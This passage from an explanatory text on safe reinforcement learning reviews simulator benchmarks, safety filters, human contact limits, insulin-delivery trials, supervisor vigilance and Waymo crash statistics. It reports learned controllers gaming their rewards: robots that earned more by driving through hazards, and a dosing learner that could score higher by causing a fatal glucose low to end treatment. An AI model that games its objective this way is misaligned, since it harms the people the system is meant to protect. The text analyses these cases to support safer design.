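The proofs about constrained training and safety filters depend on assumptions that working programs meet only approximately, so researchers also run the programs and count safety violations. They mostly do this in simulators, where a robot can crash thousands of times without hurting anyone.

### How the benchmarks are built

The standard tests go back to OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of tasks in which simulated robots have to cross a cluttered arena. Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes three robots: a simple one that turns and drives, a car with two powered wheels, and a four-legged machine. Each robot has to reach a series of goals, press the right buttons or push a box to a target. The simulator rearranges the arena before each episode, or attempt at the task, so a robot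 cannot succeed by memorising a route.

At each step, the simulator returns a reward for progress and a separate cost, which is normally 1 if the robot does something unsafe at that step and 0 otherwise. Unsafe events include entering a danger zone, knocking a fragile vase and touching one of the moving objects, called gremlins. Ray and colleagues left users of the suite to choose the limit on total cost. The usual limit is an average of 25 per episode, so a robot can spend 25 steps of every episode in danger zones and still count as safe.

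This cost measures the duration of contact but not its force. If the bracket arm were scored this way, a one-step blow to the worker's face would have a cost of 1, while resting against a sleeve for 25 steps would have a cost of 25.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the suite, which now also includes tasks where a robot must run or swim without breaking a speed limit. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) calls Safety-Gymnasium the most widely used benchmark of its kind. The original tasks are still in use, for example in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026).

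CRAX is a faster alternative that runs on graphics processors, and Tomilin and colleagues used its speed to test how reliable such comparisons are. Training the same method twice gives different policies because each run starts from different random numbers. The 95% margin of error was about 40% of the average score with three runs per method and 22% with five. On the hardest tasks, it was still about 30% after 20 runs. Most published comparisons use about five runs, which is too few to separate methods with close scores.

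Tomilin and colleagues also compared seven safe learning methods on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, with ten runs per method and an allowed cost of 25. No method was best in every case. One method, which subtracted the cost from the reward as a fixed penalty does, stayed within the limit on 88% of tasks at the easiest level, 38% at the middle level and 25% at the hardest. A method with an adjustable Lagrange multiplier did so on 88%, 100% and 100%, but it earned the highest reward of any safe method in only two of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty. These results fit the argument that a fixed penalty needs retuning whenever the task changes.

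The rankings also depend on settings unrelated to safety. On one task, a tighter limit on how much each update could change the policy raised the reward of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them above the method that had ranked first.

### Accidents in training and accidents afterwards

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the violations a robot commits during training from those its finished policy is expected to commit. The number of violations during training can be very large. In one test, a simulated hand learned to turn a pen, and dropping the pen counted as a failure. With constrained policy optimisation, the hand dropped it about 6,700 times during training.

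If developers train a policy entirely in a simulator and freeze it before it controls a real arm, the worker encounters only the finished policy. Only that policy's violations then matter for safety, because dropped pens and collisions during simulated training have no effect beyond the cost of computing.

The number of violations during training matters if the arm learns on the factory floor or keeps learning after installation. Ray and colleagues expected this to become more common because interactions with people are hard to simulate. They therefore recommend reporting the average cost over all of training as well as the final policy's reward and cost. Three recent studies differ on this point, so their violation figures are not comparable.

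### Allowing no violations

Wagner and colleagues assumed that training stays in simulation, and they measured performance at the end of training. They compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with an allowed cost of zero. Each method had five training runs of 20 million steps. The older methods kept the default settings of a standard software library, and SB-TRPO used the same value of $\beta$ on every task.

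The table gives results for four of the methods on one of the harder tasks, in which the simple robot has to reach goals among many hazards.

| Method | Episodes with no violation | Average return | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 2.4 | 18 |
| PPO-Lagrangian (adjustable multiplier) | 47% | 2.8 | 42 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 86% | −1.5 | 9.3 |
| CUP (corrects each update towards the limit) | 15% | 7.2 | 110 |

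Constrained policy optimisation looks safest here, but its negative return means that the robot was not doing its job. CUP has by far the highest return because its robot drove through the hazards. *CAPSULE* (2026) reports that, with a hopping robot, the method with the most violations also earned more reward by ignoring the limit. To correct for this, Wagner and colleagues also calculated a "safe reward", which counts the return of any episode with a violation as zero. CUP's score then falls from 7.2 to 0.95, and SB-TRPO's from 2.4 to 1.6.

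SB-TRPO, which is designed for zero violations, completed 98% to 100% of episodes without a violation on the three easier tasks, but only 66% to 79% on the four harder ones.

Checking only whether average cost is below the usual limit of 25 would miss SB-TRPO's violations. Its average cost in the table is 18, yet 32% of episodes included a violation, and those episodes must have had an average cost of about 56.

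Wagner and colleagues also raised the older methods' limit from 0 to 15. The robots became much less safe on the easier tasks and earned little extra reward. On the harder tasks, they earned modestly more reward but were clearly less safe.

### Learning from recorded data

*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings instead of by trial and error, so training causes no new violations, although some of the recordings contain unsafe behaviour. The method first adjusts the policy to reduce cost and then to increase reward, using a Lagrange multiplier to discourage the policy from exceeding the cost limit again. The policy has to stay close to the recorded behaviour throughout, because the recordings provide no evidence about what happens elsewhere.

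Researchers compared LexiSafe with five other methods on 12 tasks, using the same recordings for every method. They trained LexiSafe five times per task and tested the resulting policies over 250 episodes. LexiSafe and two of the other methods, LSPC-O and FISOR, kept their average safety cost within the limit on all 12 tasks. Another method, COptiDICE, exceeded the limit on eight.

In this table, Yang and colleagues rescaled the rewards so that they can be averaged across tasks, and cost is shown as a share of the allowed amount.

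| Method | Reward, five speed-limit tasks | Allowance used | Reward, seven other tasks | Allowance used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LexiSafe | 0.79 | 65% | 0.61 | 50% |
| LSPC-O | 0.77 | 15% | 0.54 | 23% |
| FISOR | 0.46 | 14% | 0.40 | 1% |

LexiSafe earned slightly more reward than LSPC-O but had two to four times the cost. LexiSafe ranks safety above reward, but it can still choose a higher-cost policy because Yang and colleagues treat every cost below the limit as equally safe and let reward decide between policies that meet it. This is sensible if the cost measures time spent slightly above a cautious speed, but a worker would prefer LSPC-O if it measures injuries.

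On the swimming task, LexiSafe used 92% of its allowance on average, so some individual episodes probably went over.

Yang and colleagues ran a separate test of fixed penalties in a driving simulator, with one cost for crashing and another for speeding. They tried crash weights of 10, 100, 1,000 and 5,000, and none produced an acceptable policy. A version of LexiSafe that dealt with crashes first, speeding second and reward last met both limits.

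### Filters, blending and constrained training

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that must stay safe while they learn, so its violation counts appear to be totals for all of training.

They start from a weakness of filters that switch abruptly to a fallback controller. Many different dangerous proposals lead to the same fallback action, so the learner gets little information about which proposal was better. Their method, AutoSafe, blends the two actions instead:

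$$a = (1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{learned}} + \lambda\,a_{\text{safe}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{e^{p(1-m)}-1}{e^{p}-1}.$$

Here $m$ is the safety margin, which is 1 well inside the safe set and 0 at its edge. The program learns $p$. With $p = 5$, the fallback controller contributes about 8% of the action when $m = 0.5$, 60% when $m = 0.1$, and all of it when $m = 0$.

Cao and colleagues ran each method five times on each of four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, controlling blood glucose, flying a quadrotor to a target and walking a four-legged robot over rough ground. On each task, all methods trained for the same number of steps and used the same basic learning settings. Each cell below gives the average return, then the average number of violations.

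| Method | Cart-pole | Glucose | Quadrotor | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 479 / 74 | −155 / 24 | 0.6 / 2,437 | 602 / 1,896 |
| Switching filter | 385 / 0 | −124 / 0 | 18 / 50 | 1,881 / 0.2 |
| Barrier filter | 448 / 44 | −143 / 13 | 132 / 877 | 13 / 17,502 |
| Constrained training (Lagrangian) | 475 / 99 | −193 / 24 | 0 / 262,756 | 18 / 17,825 |
| AutoSafe | 478 / 0 | −131 / 0 | 741 / 0 | 2,015 / 0 |

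Constrained training did badly because it learns about danger by committing violations. On three of the tasks, it committed more violations than a learner with no protection. These counts cover only training, so they do not measure how safe its finished policies were. Its returns on the last two tasks, however, suggest that it had learned very little.

The barrier filter's failures are weak evidence against barrier filters in general. Cao and colleagues used the limits on the machine's state directly as barrier functions, and near those limits the filter often could not find an action that satisfied them. They acknowledge that more tuning might have helped.

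AutoSafe avoided violations on the last two tasks only with a wide safety margin. When the fallback took over completely only at the edge of the safe set, AutoSafe averaged about one violation on each task. Widening the margin removed these violations but reduced the four-legged robot's return from 3,485 to 2,015. With a still wider margin, the plain switching filter also had no violations on that task, and its return of 1,970 was nearly the same as AutoSafe's. The advantage of blending is much clearer on the quadrotor, where at that wider margin AutoSafe scored 694 and the switching filter scored 23, both without violations.

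The glucose result is weak evidence about patient safety, because the test counted a violation only when glucose fell below 10 or rose above 1,000. The model's normal fasting level is 138, so a simulated patient could be dangerously ill without crossing either limit.

These results also qualify the theorem by Oh and colleagues that a perfect filter does not prevent learning in the long run. In a cart-pole test, Cao and colleagues moved the target 10 or 20 centimetres from where the fallback controller brings the cart to rest. With the switching filter, the rate of interventions stopped falling after about 20,000 steps, and learning stalled. The theorem describes where a suitable algorithm eventually ends up, so a practical program can still get stuck on the way.

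### What the simulators leave out

These tests all show whether a method stays within a stated limit in a particular simulated world, and how much reward it loses by doing so. The results could help a manufacturer choose a training method for the bracket arm, but they would not show that the trained arm was safe beside a worker.

The simulation tests contain no realistic people. The closest thing to a person in Safety Gym is a gremlin, an object that moves in a simple pattern. It doesn't simulate how a person might hesitate or come to trust the robot.

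The simulated sensors are also unusually good. By default, a Safety Gym robot's distance readings come straight from the simulator's list of objects, so a dirty lens or delayed image can't affect them. On three tasks, Tomilin and colleagues replaced such readings with images from simulated cameras that never broke down. Every method still earned less reward, and keeping to the cost limit became harder. On their other five tasks, no method learned a useful policy from images.

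Random tests also tend to miss rare events. Like the bracket arm's 100 harmless attempts, 250 test episodes without an accident prove little.

Finally, a policy may behave differently on a real machine, where friction changes, parts wear and motors respond late. Contact is especially hard to simulate, and the physics engine behind CRAX does not yet support some types of collision between rigid bodies. Of the three studies, only the one by Cao and colleagues included hardware, with three training runs on a single cart-pole. AutoSafe learned safely on it, but the test did not involve people working nearby.

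### Searching for failures

Testers can search deliberately for rare events, which random simulation seldom produces. Suppose the bracket arm hits the worker only when three things coincide: the worker reaches in early, the camera image is out of date, and the part in the gripper is unusually heavy. If each happens independently in one handover in 100, a collision happens in one handover in a million. To estimate that rate with a standard error of 10%, a tester needs about 100 collisions, and so about 100 million random simulations.

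The tester can instead make each condition occur in half of the simulations. All three then coincide in one run in eight, so 800 runs produce about 100 collisions. To recover the real rate, the tester multiplies the observed rate by the ratio of the real probability of the three conditions to their simulated probability:

$$\frac{100}{800} \times \left(\frac{0.01}{0.5}\right)^3 = 0.000001.$$

This technique, called importance sampling, gives about the same precision with 125,000 times fewer runs.

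Choosing simulation conditions by hand requires the tester to know which ones matter. When nobody knows, a program can search for them, for instance by keeping the runs in which the robot arm came closest to the worker, varying them slightly and repeating the process. Another approach is to train a second policy that controls the simulated worker and is rewarded for causing collisions. This policy may simply make the worker run into the arm, so testers usually penalise improbable behaviour.

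Any failure the search finds gives engineers something to fix, even if its probability is unknown. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because it may have missed the cases where the controller fails.

The accuracy of the estimated rate also depends on the probabilities used to calculate it. If camera images are out of date in one handover in 20 instead of one in 100, the collision rate is five times higher. If workers tend to rush when heavy parts arrive, the conditions are no longer independent, and the rate could be higher still. Testers can only get those probabilities by observing real workers and cameras.

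## Experiments with human participants

Researchers need volunteers to learn how hard a push has to be to hurt, how it feels when a machine overrides a person's steering, and how long a distracted driver takes to look up, because simulators can't show these things. The experiments are usually small and short, and researchers may not injure volunteers to find out where injury begins, so the results measure ordinary responses much better than rare harms.

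### How hard a robot may press

A robot arm that hands over brackets will sometimes touch the worker, so its designers need to know how much contact to allow. Most use the limits in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 incorporates the specification.

The specification limits both force and pressure for each region of the body. Both matter because the edge of a bracket can push as hard as a padded gripper but concentrate the force on a much smaller patch of skin.

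The pressure limits come from tests on 100 healthy adult volunteers. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a flat metal probe, 1.4 cm square with rounded edges, against 29 points on each volunteer's body and increased the pressure until the volunteer first felt pain. The limit for each point is the 75th percentile of its readings. The force limits come from a review of 188 earlier publications to find the smallest loads that could cause a minor injury such as a bruise.

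| Body region | Force limit | Pressure limit |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 110 N/cm² |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 140 N/cm² |
| Chest | 140 N | 120 to 170 N/cm² |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 190 to 300 N/cm² |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 220 to 250 N/cm² |

These figures apply when the robot traps part of the body against something solid. For a brief blow to a part that can move away, the specification doubles both limits, except on the skull, forehead and face. It also tells designers to prevent contact with the eyes, throat and face wherever reasonably practicable.

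A simple model turns a force limit into a speed limit. It treats the body part as a mass on a spring and assumes that all the energy of the impact goes into compressing the spring:

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \mu = \left(\frac{1}{m_H} + \frac{1}{m_R}\right)^{-1}.$$

Here $m_H$ and $m_R$ are the effective masses of the body part and the robot, and $k$ is the stiffness of the body part. The specification lists a mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm for a hand. If the bracket arm has an effective mass of 12 kg, it may hit a free hand at up to 1.35 m/s before the force exceeds 280 N. For the chest, which is softer but much heavier, the speed limit is 0.58 m/s. If the arm strikes the back of the hand with a bracket edge that touches only 0.2 cm² of skin, the pressure limit is stricter than the force limit and reduces the allowed speed to about 0.37 m/s.

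The limit is the 75th percentile of the recorded pain thresholds, so a push at exactly that level would have hurt about three volunteers in four. This can still be a reasonable boundary, because pain usually starts well before tissue is damaged. A robot that complies with the limit may cause some pain, but it should not cause wounds or fractures.

Pain is a less reliable guide when contact is frequent. The volunteers felt a few slow presses, which they expected. A worker who takes 480 brackets in a shift might receive dozens of small knocks in the same place, and a startled worker may pull away into something sharp.

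The sample also included only healthy adults. Someone with nerve damage may feel nothing while a gripper crushes a finger, and someone taking blood thinners may bruise badly from a push that barely hurts. The volunteers resemble factory workers fairly well but are much less like patients in a rehabilitation ward or children in a home, so a manufacturer can't assume that the limits still hold when the same arm is used in those places.

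### Sharing the controls with a safety filter

A safety filter can correct commands from both trained policies and people. The racing study *Safety with Agency* tested whether such a filter could prevent crashes without making drivers feel they had lost control.

The 83 participants were unpaid volunteers recruited at a university, and most had driven ordinary cars but never raced. They used a real steering wheel and pedals to drive a simulated BMW round the Silverstone circuit and tried to overtake a slower car. One group of 25 had no filter, one of 29 had a conventional filter and one of 29 had the new filter. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes under their group's condition, and five more without help. Before the middle session, the researchers told all three groups that they might receive AI assistance, so that expecting help would not by itself explain a difference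 between groups.

Both filters used the same neural network to estimate the safety margin. The conventional filter did nothing until the margin reached zero, then took over completely. The new one was a barrier filter that adjusted the driver's commands 30 times a second, just enough to stop the estimated margin from falling by more than 30% in one step.

Drivers with the new filter almost never left the track or hit the other car. They had significantly fewer of these failures per minute than drivers without a filter, mainly because they stayed on the track. The difference in collisions with the other car was not significant. The new filter was also not significantly safer than the conventional one.

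The two filters differed mainly in how they felt to drive with. Drivers with the new filter reported more control, a smoother drive and more satisfaction than those with the conventional one. They were also more satisfied than drivers with no filter. The new filter intervened for more of the driving time (30.3% against 19.7%) but changed the commands less (by an average of 0.184 against 0.305 on the study's scale).

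The evidence that safety improved is good, at least for staying on a simulated track, but the evidence that drivers lost no agency is weaker. Drivers without a filter gave the highest average rating for control, and the researchers inferred that the new filter preserved agency because its rating was not significantly lower. But a small study can miss a real difference. With groups of 29 and 25, a true drop of half a standard deviation would be missed more often than not. To show that no important loss occurred, the researchers needed to state beforehand how large a loss would matter, then show that all plausible losses were smaller.

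The questionnaire may also have missed a loss of agency. One of its two items on agency asked whether there were times when the vehicle wasn't doing what the driver wanted. A novice who slides off a corner without any filter could easily agree, so that item partly measures skill. The researchers defined agency as the driver's degree of control over the vehicle, and by that definition drivers must have lost some, because the filter altered their commands for almost a third of the session. The defensible conclusion is that drivers did not clearly notice the loss and were happier overall.

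In the final session, drivers who had used either filter became slower, while those who had practised alone kept improving. The researchers saw this as a possible sign of over-reliance, but the differences were not significant either, so they call for the same caution as the claim about agency. Ten minutes is also too short to show whether people come to depend on a filter. Nobody in the study could be hurt, and the driving rig did not move, so the experiment can't show how drivers would react to a correction at 150 km/h on a real road.

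### A dose that nobody can take back

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body absorb glucose from the blood, so they have to inject it. Too much insulin can kill in hours (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024, *GlucOS*), too little can kill in days, and blood glucose that stays moderately high damages blood vessels over years.

An automated insulin delivery system has a glucose sensor under the skin, an algorithm that calculates doses and a pump that delivers them. The usual aim is to keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* that most current systems are hybrids, which adjust the background dose but may still need the wearer to tell the system about meals.

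A robot arm can brake to a stop within a second, whereas insulin starts to work after 10 to 15 minutes, peaks after one or two hours and can take six hours to absorb fully. If the system gives the wearer too much insulin, it can stop the pump, but the insulin already under the skin keeps working. A safety limit therefore has to rely on predictions of blood glucose hours ahead, made from sensor readings that lag behind the current level.

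#### Practising on simulated patients

Trial and error on a real patient would be indefensible and take far too long. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that used over 2.1 million hours of data from 30 simulated patients, or about 240 years of treatment.

The best-known simulator comes from the universities of Virginia and Padova. *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials* describes its 2008 version, which contained 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children, each with different bodily parameters. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted it as a substitute for preclinical trials of algorithm-controlled pumps, so developers could go from simulation to human volunteers without testing on animals first.

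The choice of reward causes familiar trouble here. Many developers base it on a clinical risk index, which Huang and colleagues give as

$$\text{risk}(g) = 10\,\big(1.509\,[(\ln g)^{1.084} - 5.381]\big)^2,$$

where $g$ is glucose in mg/dL. A reading of 40 scores about 36 and a reading of 300 scores about 34. A reward based on this index alone would treat a level that can quickly cause a seizure as roughly equal to one that does its damage more slowly. One published reward adds a penalty of 15 for any reading of 40 or below.

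Even that penalty of −15 can backfire if every other reward is negative. Suppose ordinary treatment earns −0.2 per step and the discount factor is 0.99. Continuing indefinitely then earns a total of about −20, so a learner would score higher by causing a fatal glucose low, which ends the episode at −15. Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025), in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, warn that negative rewards encourage a controller to end treatment early. They rescaled their rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so that each further step of treatment adds to the total, and put a separate safety module after the learned policy.

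Huang and colleagues use a predictive filter that rejects any sequence of doses predicted to take glucose below 54 mg/dL. If it rejects them all, a separate safety controller takes over. Simulated adults spent 72.5% of their time in the target range, slightly more than with the baseline method, and severe highs and lows did not increase. The prediction model is itself a neural network, so the limit protects the patient only if its predictions are accurate.

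Several of these studies, including GlucOS, used versions of the same simulator. If that simulator misrepresents exercise or illness, the studies may all share the error, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

#### A neural network in fifteen people

*Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas* (Kovatchev, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of an artificial pancreas driven by a neural network. UVA School of Medicine's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* describes it as the first trial of a device driven by an extensively trained network. The researchers trained the network to imitate an existing controller that plans doses with a mathematical model of the patient. According to the trial protocol, *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023), three randomised trials had already tested that controller.

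The trial was a crossover: each of the 15 adults used both controllers in random order, serving as their own comparison. Veeva's trial listing, *Neural Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, gives 18 hours for the neural network session and describes the study as open label, meaning participants and staff knew which controller was running. The sessions took place in a hotel.

Al-Dhaleai and colleagues report that participants spent 86.1% of the time in the target range with the network and 87.5% with the original, a difference of about 15 minutes over 18 hours. They spent 1.9% of the time below 70 mg/dL with the network and 1.8% with the original. The network needed a sixth of the computation, which could let it run inside the pump.

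The trial is good evidence that a network can closely copy a proven controller under supervision. It provides little evidence about a policy that learns its own dosing rule by trial and error, because this network was trained to reproduce doses that doctors had reason to trust. The trial was also far too small to detect rare overdoses, since 15 sessions without a severe low would still be compatible with a true rate of 18%.

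In *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), Pryor and colleagues tested a smaller network in everyday life. Six adults spent a week with their usual commercial systems and a week with the network. According to the review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, 99% of the network's small doses were within about 0.03 units of what the original algorithm would have given, and the two never differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. When participants did not announce meals, they spent 67.7% of the time in range, just under the 70% that the American Diabetes Association recommends, but they no longer had to count carbohydrates.

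*Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* reports a larger and longer trial of a conventional algorithm. At home and without remote monitoring, 36 adults spent 12 days using automated insulin dosing and 12 days using a pump and sensor without it. The researchers had made their algorithm less aggressive for safety. Automated dosing raised time in range from 61% to 69% and cut time below 70 mg/dL from 3.5% to 1.6%. However, it was out of operation for almost 10% of the time, a problem that an 18-hour hotel session could easily miss.

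#### Limits around a learned dose

Engineers usually constrain a learned dosing algorithm with explicit rules. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues, 2022) lists several: stop after a maximum dose, suspend dosing if measured or predicted glucose falls below a threshold, and shut down safely if control is no longer trustworthy. The rules also need checking, because one on the list, read literally, has the controller infuse extra insulin while glucose is below its target, which would lower glucose further.

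Another option is to prevent the learned part from setting the dose. In *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery*, a network estimates the patient's condition, and a conventional planner with explicit dose limits decides how much insulin to give. So far this work has used only simulated patients.

GlucOS lets the learned model choose the dose but compares the model with a simpler controller that reacts only to measured glucose and past insulin. Venugopalan and colleagues reason that all correct dosing algorithms differ in timing but deliver the same total over a long enough period, because the total depends on what the person eats and the glucose the body makes. The learned model's running total may therefore exceed the simple controller's, but by no more than three hours' worth of background insulin.

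Suppose the wearer needs one unit of background insulin an hour. The learned model may give up to three units early because it expects a meal. If the meal never comes, the body's own glucose production should use up the extra insulin over the next three hours. The three-unit limit bounds the error, but Venugopalan and colleagues acknowledge that glucose may still fall too low during those hours.

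They tested the limit on 21 virtual patients with a sabotaged model that gave ten times the correct dose. Without the limit, the patients spent all their time below 70 mg/dL, which would probably have killed real people. With it, the patients spent an average of 78% of their time in range, compared with 88% under correct dosing. The average does not show how much of the other 22% was dangerously low.

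The limit had little effect on a well-behaved model in adults and children, but in adolescents it removed most of the model's benefit. Adolescents spent 82.0% of the time in range with the simple controller alone, 85.2% with the unrestricted learned model and 82.4% with the limited one.

#### GlucOS in use

Seven people used GlucOS, but only one, whom the researchers call Bob, let it deliver insulin. He began with the simple controller in November 2023 and switched fully to the learned model at the end of January 2024. In the first week after the switch, his glucose was in range 97.2% of the time, up from 96.3%, and never below 70 mg/dL, down from 0.67% of the time. GlucOS used the simple controller's command instead of the learned model's 27% of the time, so the result reflects both controllers. One week of data from one person can't show that the learned model caused the improvement, and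 his glucose control was already far better than most people's.

Bob's longer record is more useful as a test of the system's assumptions. GlucOS compares the observed change in glucose with the change it calculates, and suspends insulin if glucose is falling at least 30 mg/dL per hour faster than expected. Over 90 days, this check triggered 9% of the time. The researchers reviewed one week of the record with Bob and found that exercise explained all five episodes of 30 minutes or longer. The metabolic model was therefore wrong fairly often in ordinary life, and the check caught errors that the limit on the learned model was not designed to catch.

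The other six participants were students who used only the alerts, for two months. The program fits a line to the last 20 minutes of glucose readings and warns the wearer if it predicts a low within 15 minutes. The wearer can then eat sugar. Time below 70 mg/dL fell for every student, from an average of 2.7% to 1.6%, although all of them already had ordinary low-glucose alarms. There was no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from the students paying more attention during the study.

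One participant went canoeing and received no alerts, because the first version needed an internet connection. The researchers moved the alerts into the main program on the phone. They also let people choose their own thresholds, and five of the six did so.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Venugopalan and colleagues call the wearer the last line of defence. Manufacturers of partly automated cars rely on drivers in a similar way, and a factory may rely on a worker with a stop button. Experiments suggest that this defence is weakest when the machine works well for long periods and then fails without warning.

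Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators were missing targets for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer that moved round a blank dial in equal steps and occasionally made a double jump. They missed more of the double jumps after the first half hour. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton found a similar decline in a driving simulator (*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, 2018). Participants watching for hazards during a 40-minute automated drive detected fewer of them and reacted more slowly as the drive went on.

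Other experiments measure takeover time, the interval between a car's request for help and the driver's response. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers responded more slowly if they were holding a phone or looking at something else, and faster if the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover in the experiment.

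The average takeover time is a poor basis for a safeguard, because the drivers who are slow to take over are the ones who crash. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Some would surely have been faster in an emergency, but designers who allow every driver five seconds can't assume that all of them will be fast enough.

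Drivers can also take the wheel quickly and still take over badly. In *"Take over!"*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) warned simulator drivers either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Drivers given five seconds reacted sooner but generally drove worse.

In all these takeover experiments, the car warned the driver to take over. A supervisor also has to notice when a machine fails without warning, which Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) studied on a test track in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. Across three experiments, 106 drivers supervised a car that steered and braked reliably for about 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then changed lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag in their path. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had been told explicitly about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of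 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. They had seen it but had not understood in time that they needed to act.

Using a test track may have made the problem look worse than it is, since people probably trust experimenters not to let them get hurt. But half an hour is much less time than an owner has to get used to a car that never seems to fail. With 76 drivers, the crash rate for this situation could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 39%.

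Even the lower figure greatly changes a risk calculation. Suppose a controller makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours. If an engineer assumes that a supervisor catches 99% of these errors, they will predict one accident in 100,000 hours. If the supervisor misses 28%, there will be one in about 3,600 hours. Making the controller's errors rarer may reduce accidents less than the engineer predicts, because the supervisor will have even less reason to expect an error.

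An observer may not have time to stop the bracket arm. At 1.5 m/s, the arm travels four metres in 2.7 seconds and one metre in about 0.7 seconds, so someone watching from across the room can't prevent a blow to a worker standing one metre away. The stop button is still useful for slower problems, such as a gripper that keeps squeezing a trapped finger or an arm that has started passing brackets at face height.

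The GlucOS alerts gave people a much easier task. The program did the monitoring and warned wearers up to 15 minutes ahead, and they knew what to do and had every reason to do it. A manufacturer that wants to count a person as a safeguard could design for those conditions. It could then test the design by introducing silent failures after hours of uneventful work, with participants who don't know that a failure is coming.

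## Crash and injury records of deployed systems

Experiments with volunteers last minutes or weeks, so they can't reveal a failure that happens once in a million hours. Deployed machines run for far longer, around people who never signed up for a study. Calculating an accident rate from their records requires knowing how much the machines ran, and ruling out a rare harm takes more operation than most people expect.

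### How much exposure a claim needs

Suppose each handover has the same small probability $p$ of injuring the worker, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ handovers injure nobody is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives

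$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the 3% bound for the bracket arm's 100 harmless attempts. With very few trials, it is slightly too high. For the 15 hotel sessions with the artificial pancreas, it gives 20%, while the exact bound is 18%. The rule also works for time, so a machine that runs for $T$ hours without a failure probably fails less often than $3/T$ times an hour.

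One dangerous failure per million hours is a typical limit for the safety functions of an industrial robot, such as its protective stop. To support that limit from operating records alone, a manufacturer needs three million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 342 continuous years. A hundred arms working day and night would take nearly three and a half years. If one dangerous failure occurs, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million hours.

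Those hours all have to come from the same version of the controller. If the factory retrains its hundred arms every month, each version runs for about 73,000 hours, and a month without failures rules out only rates above 41 failures per million hours.

Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so an automated fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death before its makers could be 95% confident that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Koopman and Widen's figure of 222 million miles comes from the same rule and a higher death rate.

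Estimating the death rate takes much more driving than bounding it. The 95% margin of error in a count of $N$ deaths is roughly $1.96/\sqrt{N}$ of the count, so an estimate good to within 20% needs about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles.

### Waymo's record through June 2026

The largest record for a learning-based controller operating among the public comes from Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities. Waymo reports on its safety page that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

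| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

These figures include crashes that were entirely another driver's fault, and injuries to anyone involved, inside or outside the Waymo car.

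The last row is based on very few crashes. A 95% reduction that amounts to 55 fewer crashes implies about three crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. If the benchmark of 58 is right, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, because such a small count varies by chance. Even an 85% reduction would be a very large improvement.

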